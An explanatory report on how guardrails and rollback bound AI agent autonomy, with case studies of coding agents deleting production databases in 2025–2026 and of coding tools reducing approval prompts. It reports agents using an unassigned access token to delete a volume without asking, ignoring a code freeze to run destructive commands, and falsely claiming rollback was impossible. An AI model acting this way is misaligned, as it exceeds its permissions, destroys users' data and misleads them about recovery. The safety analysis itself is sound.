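# Guardrails and rollback as conditions for giving AI systems more autonomy

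## What autonomy, guardrails and rollback mean, and why autonomy is made to depend on the other two

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by using software tools, for example to edit files, change database records, send messages or issue payments. Most current agents combine a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, with a program that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving each action.

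Businesses want AI agents to have autonomy, meaning the freedom to act without a person's approval, because approval takes time. Approving 1,000 actions at thirty seconds each fills a working day. But an agent acting alone can make a mistake that nobody sees until the harm has happened. The usual advice is therefore to give agents more autonomy only with guardrails, which are technical or policy restrictions on the actions an agent can take, and rollback, which means reversing an action it has already taken. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a version of this advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). They recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases and, until security practice matures, putting reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

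### A ladder of autonomy

Engineers classified automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. Four levels are enough for most business agents.

An agent that looks after customer accounts at an online shop could work at any of four levels of autonomy. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. At the lowest level, the agent suggests what to do. It drafts a reply and recommends a refund, and an employee does the rest. At the second level, it acts after approval. It fills in the refund but stops at an approval gate, a point at which the system must wait for a person's permission. At the third, it acts within limits,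 paying refunds of up to $100 without asking and passing anything larger to an employee. At the highest level, it acts unattended. It works through the night's queue, paying refunds, correcting addresses and closing duplicate accounts, and the staff find out in the morning what it did. The $100 limit can still apply at this level, but no employee is there to handle exceptions who might notice something odd.

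*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent consults the user only in risky situations that someone specified beforehand, which is close to the shop agent acting within limits. An agent that needs the user's approval before every step is much lower on the scale.

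Feng and his co-authors mainly argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it need not rise with the agent's ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which shrinks when an agent has fewer tools. Few people would worry about an agent running unsupervised all day if its only tool were a calculator. Guardrails extend this approach to more useful agents, with the organisation limiting what an agent can do and supervising it less in return.

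### Instructions, permissions and isolation

Suppose the shop wants its agent never to delete the account of a customer who has an order on the way. The easiest guardrail to add is a sentence saying so in the agent's written instructions. The model reads that sentence along with everything else it is given, including the customer's own message, and will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. The six agencies warn that agents built on language models may bypass such instructions in pursuit of an objective, and that attackers can plant their own instructions in the material an agent reads, known as prompt injection.

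A hard limit is a guardrail enforced by software outside the model, so the model cannot override it. For example, the shop's database checks each request against the rights of the agent's login and rejects any attempt to delete an account with an open order, whatever reasoning led to the attempt.

Isolation cuts the agent off from other systems. The shop can run it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no network route to the payroll system and no password for the backups. Isolation still helps when somebody has set a permission too generously, because a permission only governs what a request may do once it reaches a system, and isolation can keep it from getting there. It is meant to shrink the blast radius, which is everything that one mistaken action can damage.

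Hard limits stop only what someone thought to forbid. The agencies describe an invented case in which an organisation gives a software-update agent write access across the file system. An insider asks it to install a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions cover both. The shop's refund ceiling has the same gap. It blocks a $5,000 refund but allows a $90 refund to the wrong customer. It also allows 500 of them unless the shop caps the daily total. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool does not show that anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

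### Three things called rollback

On Tuesday the shop installs a new version of its agent. By noon the agent has closed forty accounts that it mistook for duplicates. The manager asks for a rollback, which the staff could reasonably understand in three ways.

They could reopen the forty accounts, which undoes the agent's actions. They could reinstall Monday's version of the agent, which should prevent further wrong closures. Or they could withdraw some of the agent's authority, so that it closes an account only after an employee approves. The last two options leave the forty customers locked out. The agencies' guidance covers all three, recommending reversibility after a task, a way to return to "known-good agent behaviours", and a readiness to roll back "autonomy and access" after failures.

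Strictly speaking, only reopening the accounts is rollback. A feature that a supplier advertises as rollback may only reinstall last week's software, which would not restore customer records the agent deleted this morning. A well-run company would want all three remedies, along with a stop control that lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agent while it is running. Halting comes first, because otherwise the agent could keep closing accounts while others are being reopened.

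### Why restoring the agent's memory does not restore the world

Many agent products offer checkpoints, saved copies of state to which the system can return. Checkpoints vary considerably in what they contain. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. The first is the agent's context, made up of the conversation so far, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. Because this is data, the operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world as the agent's actions have changed it, which can only sometimes be reversed. They observe that a better planner cannot unsend an email that has already arrived.

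*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in existing tools. Some frameworks for building agents save the conversation, intermediate results and progress through a task, but rewinding these does not undo a database update. Sandbox checkpoints also restore local files and running programs, but nothing outside the sandbox. The paper gives the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores the sandbox to an earlier moment, the report reverts but the database does not, so the two no longer match.

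The opposite mismatch occurs if staff restore the database but not the agent's memory. The agent then keeps working from a record of changes that have been undone.

A partial restore can add to the damage. Suppose the shop's agent pays the $60 refund and then crashes, and the operator returns it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. With no record of having paid, the agent pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent systems built around this problem, in which restoring a checkpoint repeats an action that has already taken effect outside the system, unless the software keeps a separate record of such actions. Few researchers have built rollback mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found them in 27 of 435 works.

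### Transactions and sagas

Database designers faced the same difficulty decades ago, and most of the current proposals for agents build on their solutions. The basic tool is the transaction, a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. When the shop moves $60 from its compensation fund to a customer's store credit, the database must subtract from one balance and add to the other. If the machine fails between the two steps, the database uses a log of the old values to undo the subtraction, so nobody ever sees the incomplete transfer.

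This protection lasts only until the transaction is complete. Gray (1981) explained in *The Transaction Concept* that the effects are then permanent, and the only way to alter them is to run a further transaction. He also distinguished "real actions", such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, which nobody can undo once they have happened. Cancelling a database entry for a withdrawal, for example, does not return the banknotes to the machine.

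A database normally keeps a transaction all-or-nothing by locking the records involved until the end, so if a task lasts for hours, anyone else who needs those records has to wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, T1, T2, ..., Tn, each of which releases its records as soon as it finishes. For each step that might need reversing, the programmer writes a compensating step, C1, C2 and so on. The system then guarantees that either the whole sequence T1 to Tn runs, or it stops after some step Tj and the compensating steps run in reverse order, from Cj back to C1.

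For a replacement order in the shop, T1 could reserve a new lamp, T2 could charge the customer the difference in price, and T3 could book a courier. If the booking fails, C2 refunds the charge and C1 releases the lamp. C1 has to do this by adding one to the current stock figure, not by restoring the old one. If there were 20 lamps before the reservation and another customer has bought one since, the correct figure afterwards is 19, and writing back 20 would erase the other sale. Garcia-Molina and Salem use airline seats to show that a compensating step reverses the meaning of the original action but does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state.

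An action can be reversed in two ways. Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. Compensation is a new action that offsets the earlier one without fully erasing it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer returning goods. The shop may give a refund or only store credit. The sale may have put the customer on a mailing list. It may also have triggered an order to the supplier, and someone must then decide whether to cancel it. The shop's books end up consistent, but they may differ from what they would have been without the sale.

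Some actions are hard to compensate for. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain a mistaken first one, and a stop-payment message for a cheque, but they concede that there may be no remedy for firing a missile. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the action's effects.

Compensating steps can also fail. A refund may bounce because the customer has closed the bank account, or the code may contain a bug that recurs on every attempt. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe such a system as stuck, because it can neither finish the step nor cancel it. They suggest either switching to a spare version of the step that uses another method or having a programmer repair it by hand. They admit that relying on manual repair is inelegant, and for an agent that runs overnight, it means somebody must be on call.

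*Planarian* applies the saga idea to agents. The system takes snapshots of local files and programs, records a compensating action for each supported change to a remote service, and runs those actions when someone asks to go back. It therefore depends on those actions existing and succeeding. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) instead proposes that outside services tag everything they do for a given task, so that they can revert all of its effects together. Currently, after an agent triggers a mistaken payment, its operator has little to work with beyond a compensating payment and an identifier that stops the same request from going through twice. Until services adopt such tagging, how much an operator can undo depends largely on what other companies support.

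### The reasoning as a formula

When an employee approves each action, the employee is a safeguard, if an imperfect one. Removing the approval removes that safeguard, and something has to take its place. Guardrails do part of the work before an action happens and rollback does part of it afterwards. A simple formula for the expected loss per day shows how they combine:

Daily loss = n·p·(1 − g)·[r·C + (1 − r)·L]

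Here n is the number of actions a day and p is the share of them that are errors, so n·p is the number of errors a day. The guardrails block a share g of those errors. The shop recovers from a share r of the rest, at a cost of C each time. Each error it doesn't recover from costs L.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, which makes one error a day. Guardrails block 90 percent of errors, and recovery succeeds 95 percent of the time. A successful recovery costs $200 in staff time, while an unrecovered error costs $50,000. An error that gets past the guardrails then costs 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,690 on average. Only a tenth of errors get past, so the expected loss is $269 a day. The same arithmetic with one or both protections missing gives these figures:

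| Protections in place | Share blocked (g) | Share recovered (r) | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and rollback | 0.9 | 0.95 | $269 |
| Rollback only | 0 | 0.95 | $2,690 |
| Guardrails only | 0.9 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the structure of the calculation explains the advice. Guardrails cut the loss by a factor of 10 and rollback by a factor of almost 19, so together they cut it by a factor of about 186. This assumes that the errors that get past the guardrails are no harder to reverse than the ones the guardrails catch. That may be false for a company that blocks deletions but not outgoing emails, since a sent email can be harder to reverse than a deletion.

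More autonomy usually means more actions, since the agent no longer waits for anyone. If the shop lets it take ten times as many actions, 10,000 a day, with both protections in place, the expected loss rises from $269 to $2,690. That is the same as the expected loss at the old volume with no guardrails. To get back to $269, the shop would have to block 99 percent of errors instead of 90, or make the agent ten times as accurate.

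The losses are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. At 1,000 actions a day, about one error gets past the guardrails every ten days, and most of these errors cost $200. The $50,000 loss occurs about once in 200 days and accounts for $250 of the $269 average daily loss. If errors are independent, a shop that tries out the agent for three months has a 64 percent chance of never seeing the large loss, so a trial without one is weak evidence that recovery works.

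The value of r is the product of three chances: that someone notices the error in time, that an intact copy of the old state then exists, and that restoring from the copy works. For r to reach 95 percent, each must be a little above 98 percent. If each is 90 percent, r falls to 73 percent and the daily loss rises from $269 to about $1,370.

Noticing a mistake in time means noticing it within the undo window, while the action can still be reversed. A shop might keep deleted accounts for seven days before erasing them for good. Autonomy makes noticing in time harder, because if an agent acts unattended over a long weekend, half the window may pass before anyone looks.

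People have long worried about keeping the backup copy intact. Gray illustrated the problem with Hansel and Gretel, whose trail of crumbs was a log for retracing their steps until a bird ate it. He advised keeping such records on several devices that do not fail for the same reasons. Even with backups, the only good evidence that a restore will work is a restore drill, in which staff carry out a real recovery, time it and check the result.

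The formula fails when a single action destroys both the data and its backup, as coding agents have done with company databases. It assumes that the error doesn't affect the backup and that every unrecovered error costs the same. If the shop's agent has a login that can delete both the customer database and its backups, then for that mistake r is zero and L may rise from $50,000 to the value of the business.

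Suppose one error in a thousand is of this kind and costs $20 million. At the original volume, and with guardrails that catch 90 percent of these errors too, such an error would happen about once in 27 years, far too rarely to show up in any record of past recoveries. It would still add $2,000 a day to the expected loss, more than seven times the $269 the formula gave. Better recovery from ordinary mistakes would not reduce that figure, but it would help to keep an isolated copy of the data that no login available to the agent can reach.

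## Production databases deleted by coding agents, 2025 and 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. For two days, the company believed that the same action had also deleted its backups. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day, and the incident became the best-known case of its kind.

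### The deletion at PocketOS

Software companies usually run at least two copies of their product. Customers use the production copy, and developers test changes in the staging copy, where mistakes should do no harm. PocketOS rented storage from the hosting company Railway. For coding, PocketOS used Cursor, an agent that writes software and runs commands for a developer, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

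According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not what the system expected. Without asking, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. To do this it needed an access token, which a program uses in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volume's identifier and the command to delete it. The volume, which held the production database, was deleted in nine seconds.

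PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Staff can use such a backup to restore a corrupted table, but not to recover from the loss of the whole volume.

The guardrails on the agent's side were written instructions, including one never to guess and one not to run destructive commands in git, the system that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Neither stopped the deletion request. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and may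 be appeasing the user. The deletion request, which Railway has published, is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

### Why Railway accepted the request

Railway's account comes from one of its employees, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's programming interface (API), through which other software sends it instructions, let any program with a valid token run any command the token covered. Customers' deployment scripts depended on this. The agent presented a valid token, so its command ran just as a script's would have.

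Crane complains that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

The narrower tokens might not have helped. They limit where a program can act, but Crane also complains that they don't limit what it can do there. PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains. A token confined to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's disk, while one that could only change domains could not have.

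Anyone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse it, because Railway queued those deletions and emailed the customer a restoration link. Deletions through the API skipped the queue, which left programs without an undo window even though they can do the same damage much faster than a person working by hand.

A customer had told Railway about this gap eleven days earlier. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API and lost a production database. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer described the deletion as their own mistake and did not mention an agent.

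### How long the outage lasted and where the data came from

*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the OECD's AI incident monitor, records a "30-hour outage". Crane's post gives a similar figure for the time since the deletion. He wrote on the Saturday that after more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had loaded an old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records.

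The gaps lasted longer. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, probably because of time zones.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, in which he says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a shocked reply. Most likely, the technical work took half an hour and PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for the right person at Railway to start it.

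Accounts of the backups differ because Railway could see backups that Crane could not. The newest one he could recover himself was three months old. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" of customers' data, even for customers who have set up none of their own. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so they may have survived too. He does not say which copy Railway used, but reports that the customer got all its data back.

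So a recent copy existed throughout, but PocketOS did not know about it and could not reach it. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up to PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the old backup, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The eventual recovery came too late to prevent that day's work, and PocketOS presumably had to reconcile the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered in the meantime.

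A hidden copy had saved another business two months earlier. alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on 26 February 2026. The owner used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a stored inventory. He had left the inventory on his old computer, so Terraform began duplicating infrastructure that already existed. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent loaded the archived inventory, which listed the real production system, and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list.

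The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services, found a copy that the owner could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick response, he had to upgrade to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill.

Neither business could have counted on this. When antjanlaban asked Railway whether any copy of the deleted volume survived, the employee who replied publicly did not mention disaster backups.

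### What a 48-hour delay leaves unsolved

Railway's main change was to extend soft deletion to the API, so that data deleted through it is first hidden and then erased after 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. It encourages customers to connect AI tools through a service with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of permitted operations.

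The company also promoted a feature named Guardrails that lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a team. Abdelwahab lists the two restrictions available at the time, one on creating public web addresses and the other on a type of public network connection. Neither would have stopped the deletion of a volume.

Soft deletion of storage volumes does not protect against commands that delete records inside a database. After the PocketOS case, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A database command had erased the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer had read about Railway's disaster backups and asked the company to check for one. The answer on the forum was that the PocketOS safeguards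 did not apply because the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse the deletion without backups that the customer had set up. The customer tried to reconstruct the data from the database's internal log, and said Railway's post had implied wider protection than existed. An agent with a database login can do the same damage without contacting Railway's API.

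The window is also short for a small business. If a database is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the window closes on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

The delay also doesn't restrict tokens that allow too much. An agent with an account-wide token can do more than delete a disk. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, where a reply confirmed the new grace period, customers were still asking for tokens with narrower permissions.

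### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Replit's coding agent gave a user false information about whether he could recover his data. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. The user, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was building an application. He declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and by SaaStr's count gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and after some of its database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on live business data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the loss at thousands of entries.

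The freeze was a written instruction with nothing to enforce it. The agent could reach the live data because the development and production versions of the application shared a database. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for this, since Lemkin had assumed each had its own.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces the post in which Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually, which may mean only that he had to start the process himself. He could have checked the agent's answer in Replit's introductory documentation. The Stack found that it already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Neon, which supplies the databases behind Replit's applications, typically keeps up to seven days of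 history and can restore a database to any moment in that period.

If Lemkin had believed the false answer and spent the following week rebuilding his records by hand, the history might have expired, making the loss permanent. In terms of the earlier formula, an intact copy existed and restoring it worked, but Lemkin almost didn't try.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and added a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Of these changes, only the separation clearly removes the cause of the deletion. Replit says the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy, a restriction that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. An agent that ignores a freeze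 can still damage the development database, but Replit includes that database's contents in its checkpoints, so the user can restore it.

### A production database mistaken for a disposable one

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent emptied a developer's live database on 28 July 2026. The database belonged to a personal project and was hosted by the company Supabase. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to it and allowed the model to run commands and repair problems by itself. Antipov (2026) explains the technical error in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

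The agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Prisma uses files called migrations, which record each past change in order. To compare the recorded structure with another one, it can empty a scratch database, known as a shadow database, and replay all the migrations there. The agent ran a comparison command and gave the address of the production database as the shadow. Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

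All 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations contained no record of them.

Within minutes, this agent wrote that it had to stop and check for harm, and then that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. This was far more useful to its user than the false answer Lemkin got, but it could not bring back the data. The developer recovered only part of the data from backups and more from other places where it survived, and had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The harm was small because little depended on the project, but a business with the same backups would have suffered much more.

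Will Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source database tool, confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool wipes a shadow database without prompting for confirmation. The tool usually creates this database automatically, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so users supply the address of one themselves. The documentation warns them not to use the production database's address.

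### How common these deletions are

Nobody has a reliable count of the production databases that coding agents have deleted. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Nobody can calculate a rate from known cases either, because nobody knows how many agents worked on production databases without deleting them.

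Public records of these incidents are mostly based on posts by the people affected. The entry for the July 2026 deletion cites three reports, which are the developer's Reddit post and two articles on other websites. One of those articles dates the event to early August, after Antipov had written about it. The OECD labels its summary of the PocketOS case as AI-generated, and the summary lists significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes Lemkin's data as deleted without rollback, although the rollback worked. A tally based on such entries can count one event twice or count a temporary loss as permanent. It will also miss companies that restored their data without publicizing the incident.

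The records show that the problem affects more than one developer's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding product Antigravity describes losing an entire Supabase database while using Gemini 3.1 Pro to try to fix an administrator's access. Some losses may also be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers a production that reportedly lost months of work and could not air.

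### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Railway most. It let one request delete a production disk without confirmation, kept backups on that same disk, issued tokens with too much power, and could not give him a recovery plan a day later. Cooper told Leib that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Railway can also fairly argue that the request was valid, that customers' scripts relied on immediate execution, and that its documentation described the deletion as permanent. But Railway already considered a 48-hour delay necessary for people using its dashboard, and antjanlaban's loss shows that the API was dangerous even when no AI was involved.

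Critics fault PocketOS for how it stored the token. One reply in sungkhum's thread said customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file "like this guy did". Crane answers that he would never have stored the token had he known it could delete volumes, and Abdelwahab's admission about the set-up process supports him. The company also had no recent backup outside Railway, which is harder to excuse because, by Crane's own account, Railway's documentation disclosed that deleting a volume would also delete its backups.

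Crane faults Cursor by citing its advertised protections, which included stopping commands that could "alter or destroy production environments". He adds that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent, after the agent had deleted files despite an instruction to halt. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Cursor could argue that the rule the agent quoted covers git commands, and deleting a Railway volume isn't one. It could also argue that the agent sent an ordinary web request, which was destructive only because of how Railway's API handled it. That defence is reasonable for the written rule, but it makes the advertised protection look weaker, because an agent can reach most outside services through ordinary web requests.

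Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility. The model can be blamed for using a credential that nobody had given it for the task and deleting something it had not identified. In its defence, every model makes some errors, and the companies around it chose what those errors could affect. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model on the market. That rebuts the charge that he was careless, but it also shows that a better model does not replace a hard limit.

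Madden goes further and blames such deletions on tools rather than agents. He had a commercial interest in this argument, since his employer was about to release a version of Prisma with no shadow database. The argument fits the July case well but the DataTalks.Club case less well. There the agent had advised the owner to keep his new project's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. The owner, who calls the incident his own fault, refused so he could save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

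### The measure that would have changed each outcome

In each of the four cases, one fairly cheap measure would probably have been enough.

| Incident | Measure | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases, with no write access to production | The agent deletes development data |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deletion protection on the database | The destroy command fails when it reaches the database |
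| PocketOS, April 2026 | Soft deletion in the API | Crane notices within minutes and cancels the deletion |
| Personal project, July 2026 | A copied database for the agent and no production login | Prisma empties the copy |

The measures protect against different failures. Soft deletion of volumes would not have helped in July 2026, when the tables lost their contents but the hosted database stayed in place. Deletion protection is a setting that someone must switch off before a database can be deleted, but the owner of DataTalks.Club notes that a command can still switch it off. It protects against accidents, but an agent with enough permissions could disable it while carrying out its task. A recent backup with another company would also have helped PocketOS, though the company would still have had some downtime and lost whatever customers had entered since the last copy.

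The table leaves out approval gates because they might not have worked. The owner of DataTalks.Club saw the agent's reason for running the destroy command, thought it logical and did not intervene. In the July 2026 incident, the command was "prisma migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. To catch the mistake, a person would have had to notice that one of the command's addresses belonged to the production database. Crane proposes a stricter gate for deletions, in which a person must type the volume's name or confirm by text message. That might have worked at PocketOS, because the request would have named a volume that nobody had asked to delete.

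The incidents had different effects on the agents' autonomy. The owner of DataTalks.Club stopped letting his agent run commands or write files, and now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also added backups outside Terraform's control and a daily automated test that restores one of them. Crane told Leib that he would keep using AI every day, although he thought the existing tools were built on the assumption that a human would be in the loop. Replit stopped its agent from writing to production data but still lets it change the development database, where it does most of its work.

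## How coding agents came to run with fewer approvals

In the same months that agents deleted the databases described above, the companies that make coding agents were removing approval prompts from their products. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic has published the changes and some of the measurements behind them. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. By November, a new session normally began with a second AI model reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user. Cursor, which PocketOS was using, and OpenAI's Codex moved in the same direction but chose different defaults.

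### From manual approval to auto mode

The first large change was a sandbox, which Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions. Anthropic released it as a research preview and warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that it reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

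Anthropic's *Permission modes* extends that default to every plan when a person starts a session in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Scripts that run with nobody present still start in manual mode. Users can choose among six modes:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Who or what decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | The user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file changes inside the project | The user |
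| Plan | Research, with edits normally blocked | The user, who approves a plan first |
| Auto | Most actions | A second model |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and those approved in advance | Nobody, because the program refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | The user, for a few actions such as deleting the home directory |

Many users had loosened the controls before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked in each turn, the stretch between one user message and the next. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study.

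In the same summary, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. This suggests that they had stopped checking each action beforehand and were watching the work instead. Part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting, since the product asked about every action by default. People who disliked the agent's work had presumably also quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the rate among those who remained.

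Watching is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly taking the wrong approach to a task, but it is much less useful against a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### Allow and deny lists

The simplest way to reduce approval prompts is a list of rules. In Claude Code, each rule allows a tool or command, denies it, or makes the program ask first. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic stresses in its documentation that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode.

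However, the rules for shell commands compare text, so they can miss an operation that is written in a different way. Anthropic therefore says such a rule covers the form the agent usually produces, and advises against treating it as a security boundary. A database login without permission to delete is a firmer limit.

Allow lists also tend to grow too wide. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. It isn't clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, about half or more of the people who wrote rules had given up most of the protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human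 oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules this broad while it is on.

According to Cursor's documentation from May 2026, a command on the allowlist runs without a prompt and outside the sandbox, so a single entry removes two protections. In Claude Code, an allowed command stays inside the sandbox if the user has turned one on, but if it fails there, the same rule also approves a second attempt outside the sandbox.

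### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. The operating system checks each attempt to write a file or open a network connection, and applies the same limits to any programs the command starts. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need approval to contact a new internet domain. Since the damage they can do is limited, Claude Code can run them without asking first.

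The three products have different sandbox defaults. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with network access turned off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Run Modes* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation, Cursor's default mode sandboxes shell commands when it can, and the sandbox blocks network access unless the user configures it otherwise.

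Reading files is usually less restricted than writing them. Cursor's *Run Modes* lets the agent read files outside the project without approval by default, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that sandboxed commands could read most of the computer. An agent can therefore come across a stray access token, as happened at PocketOS, although a network block would make the token harder to use.

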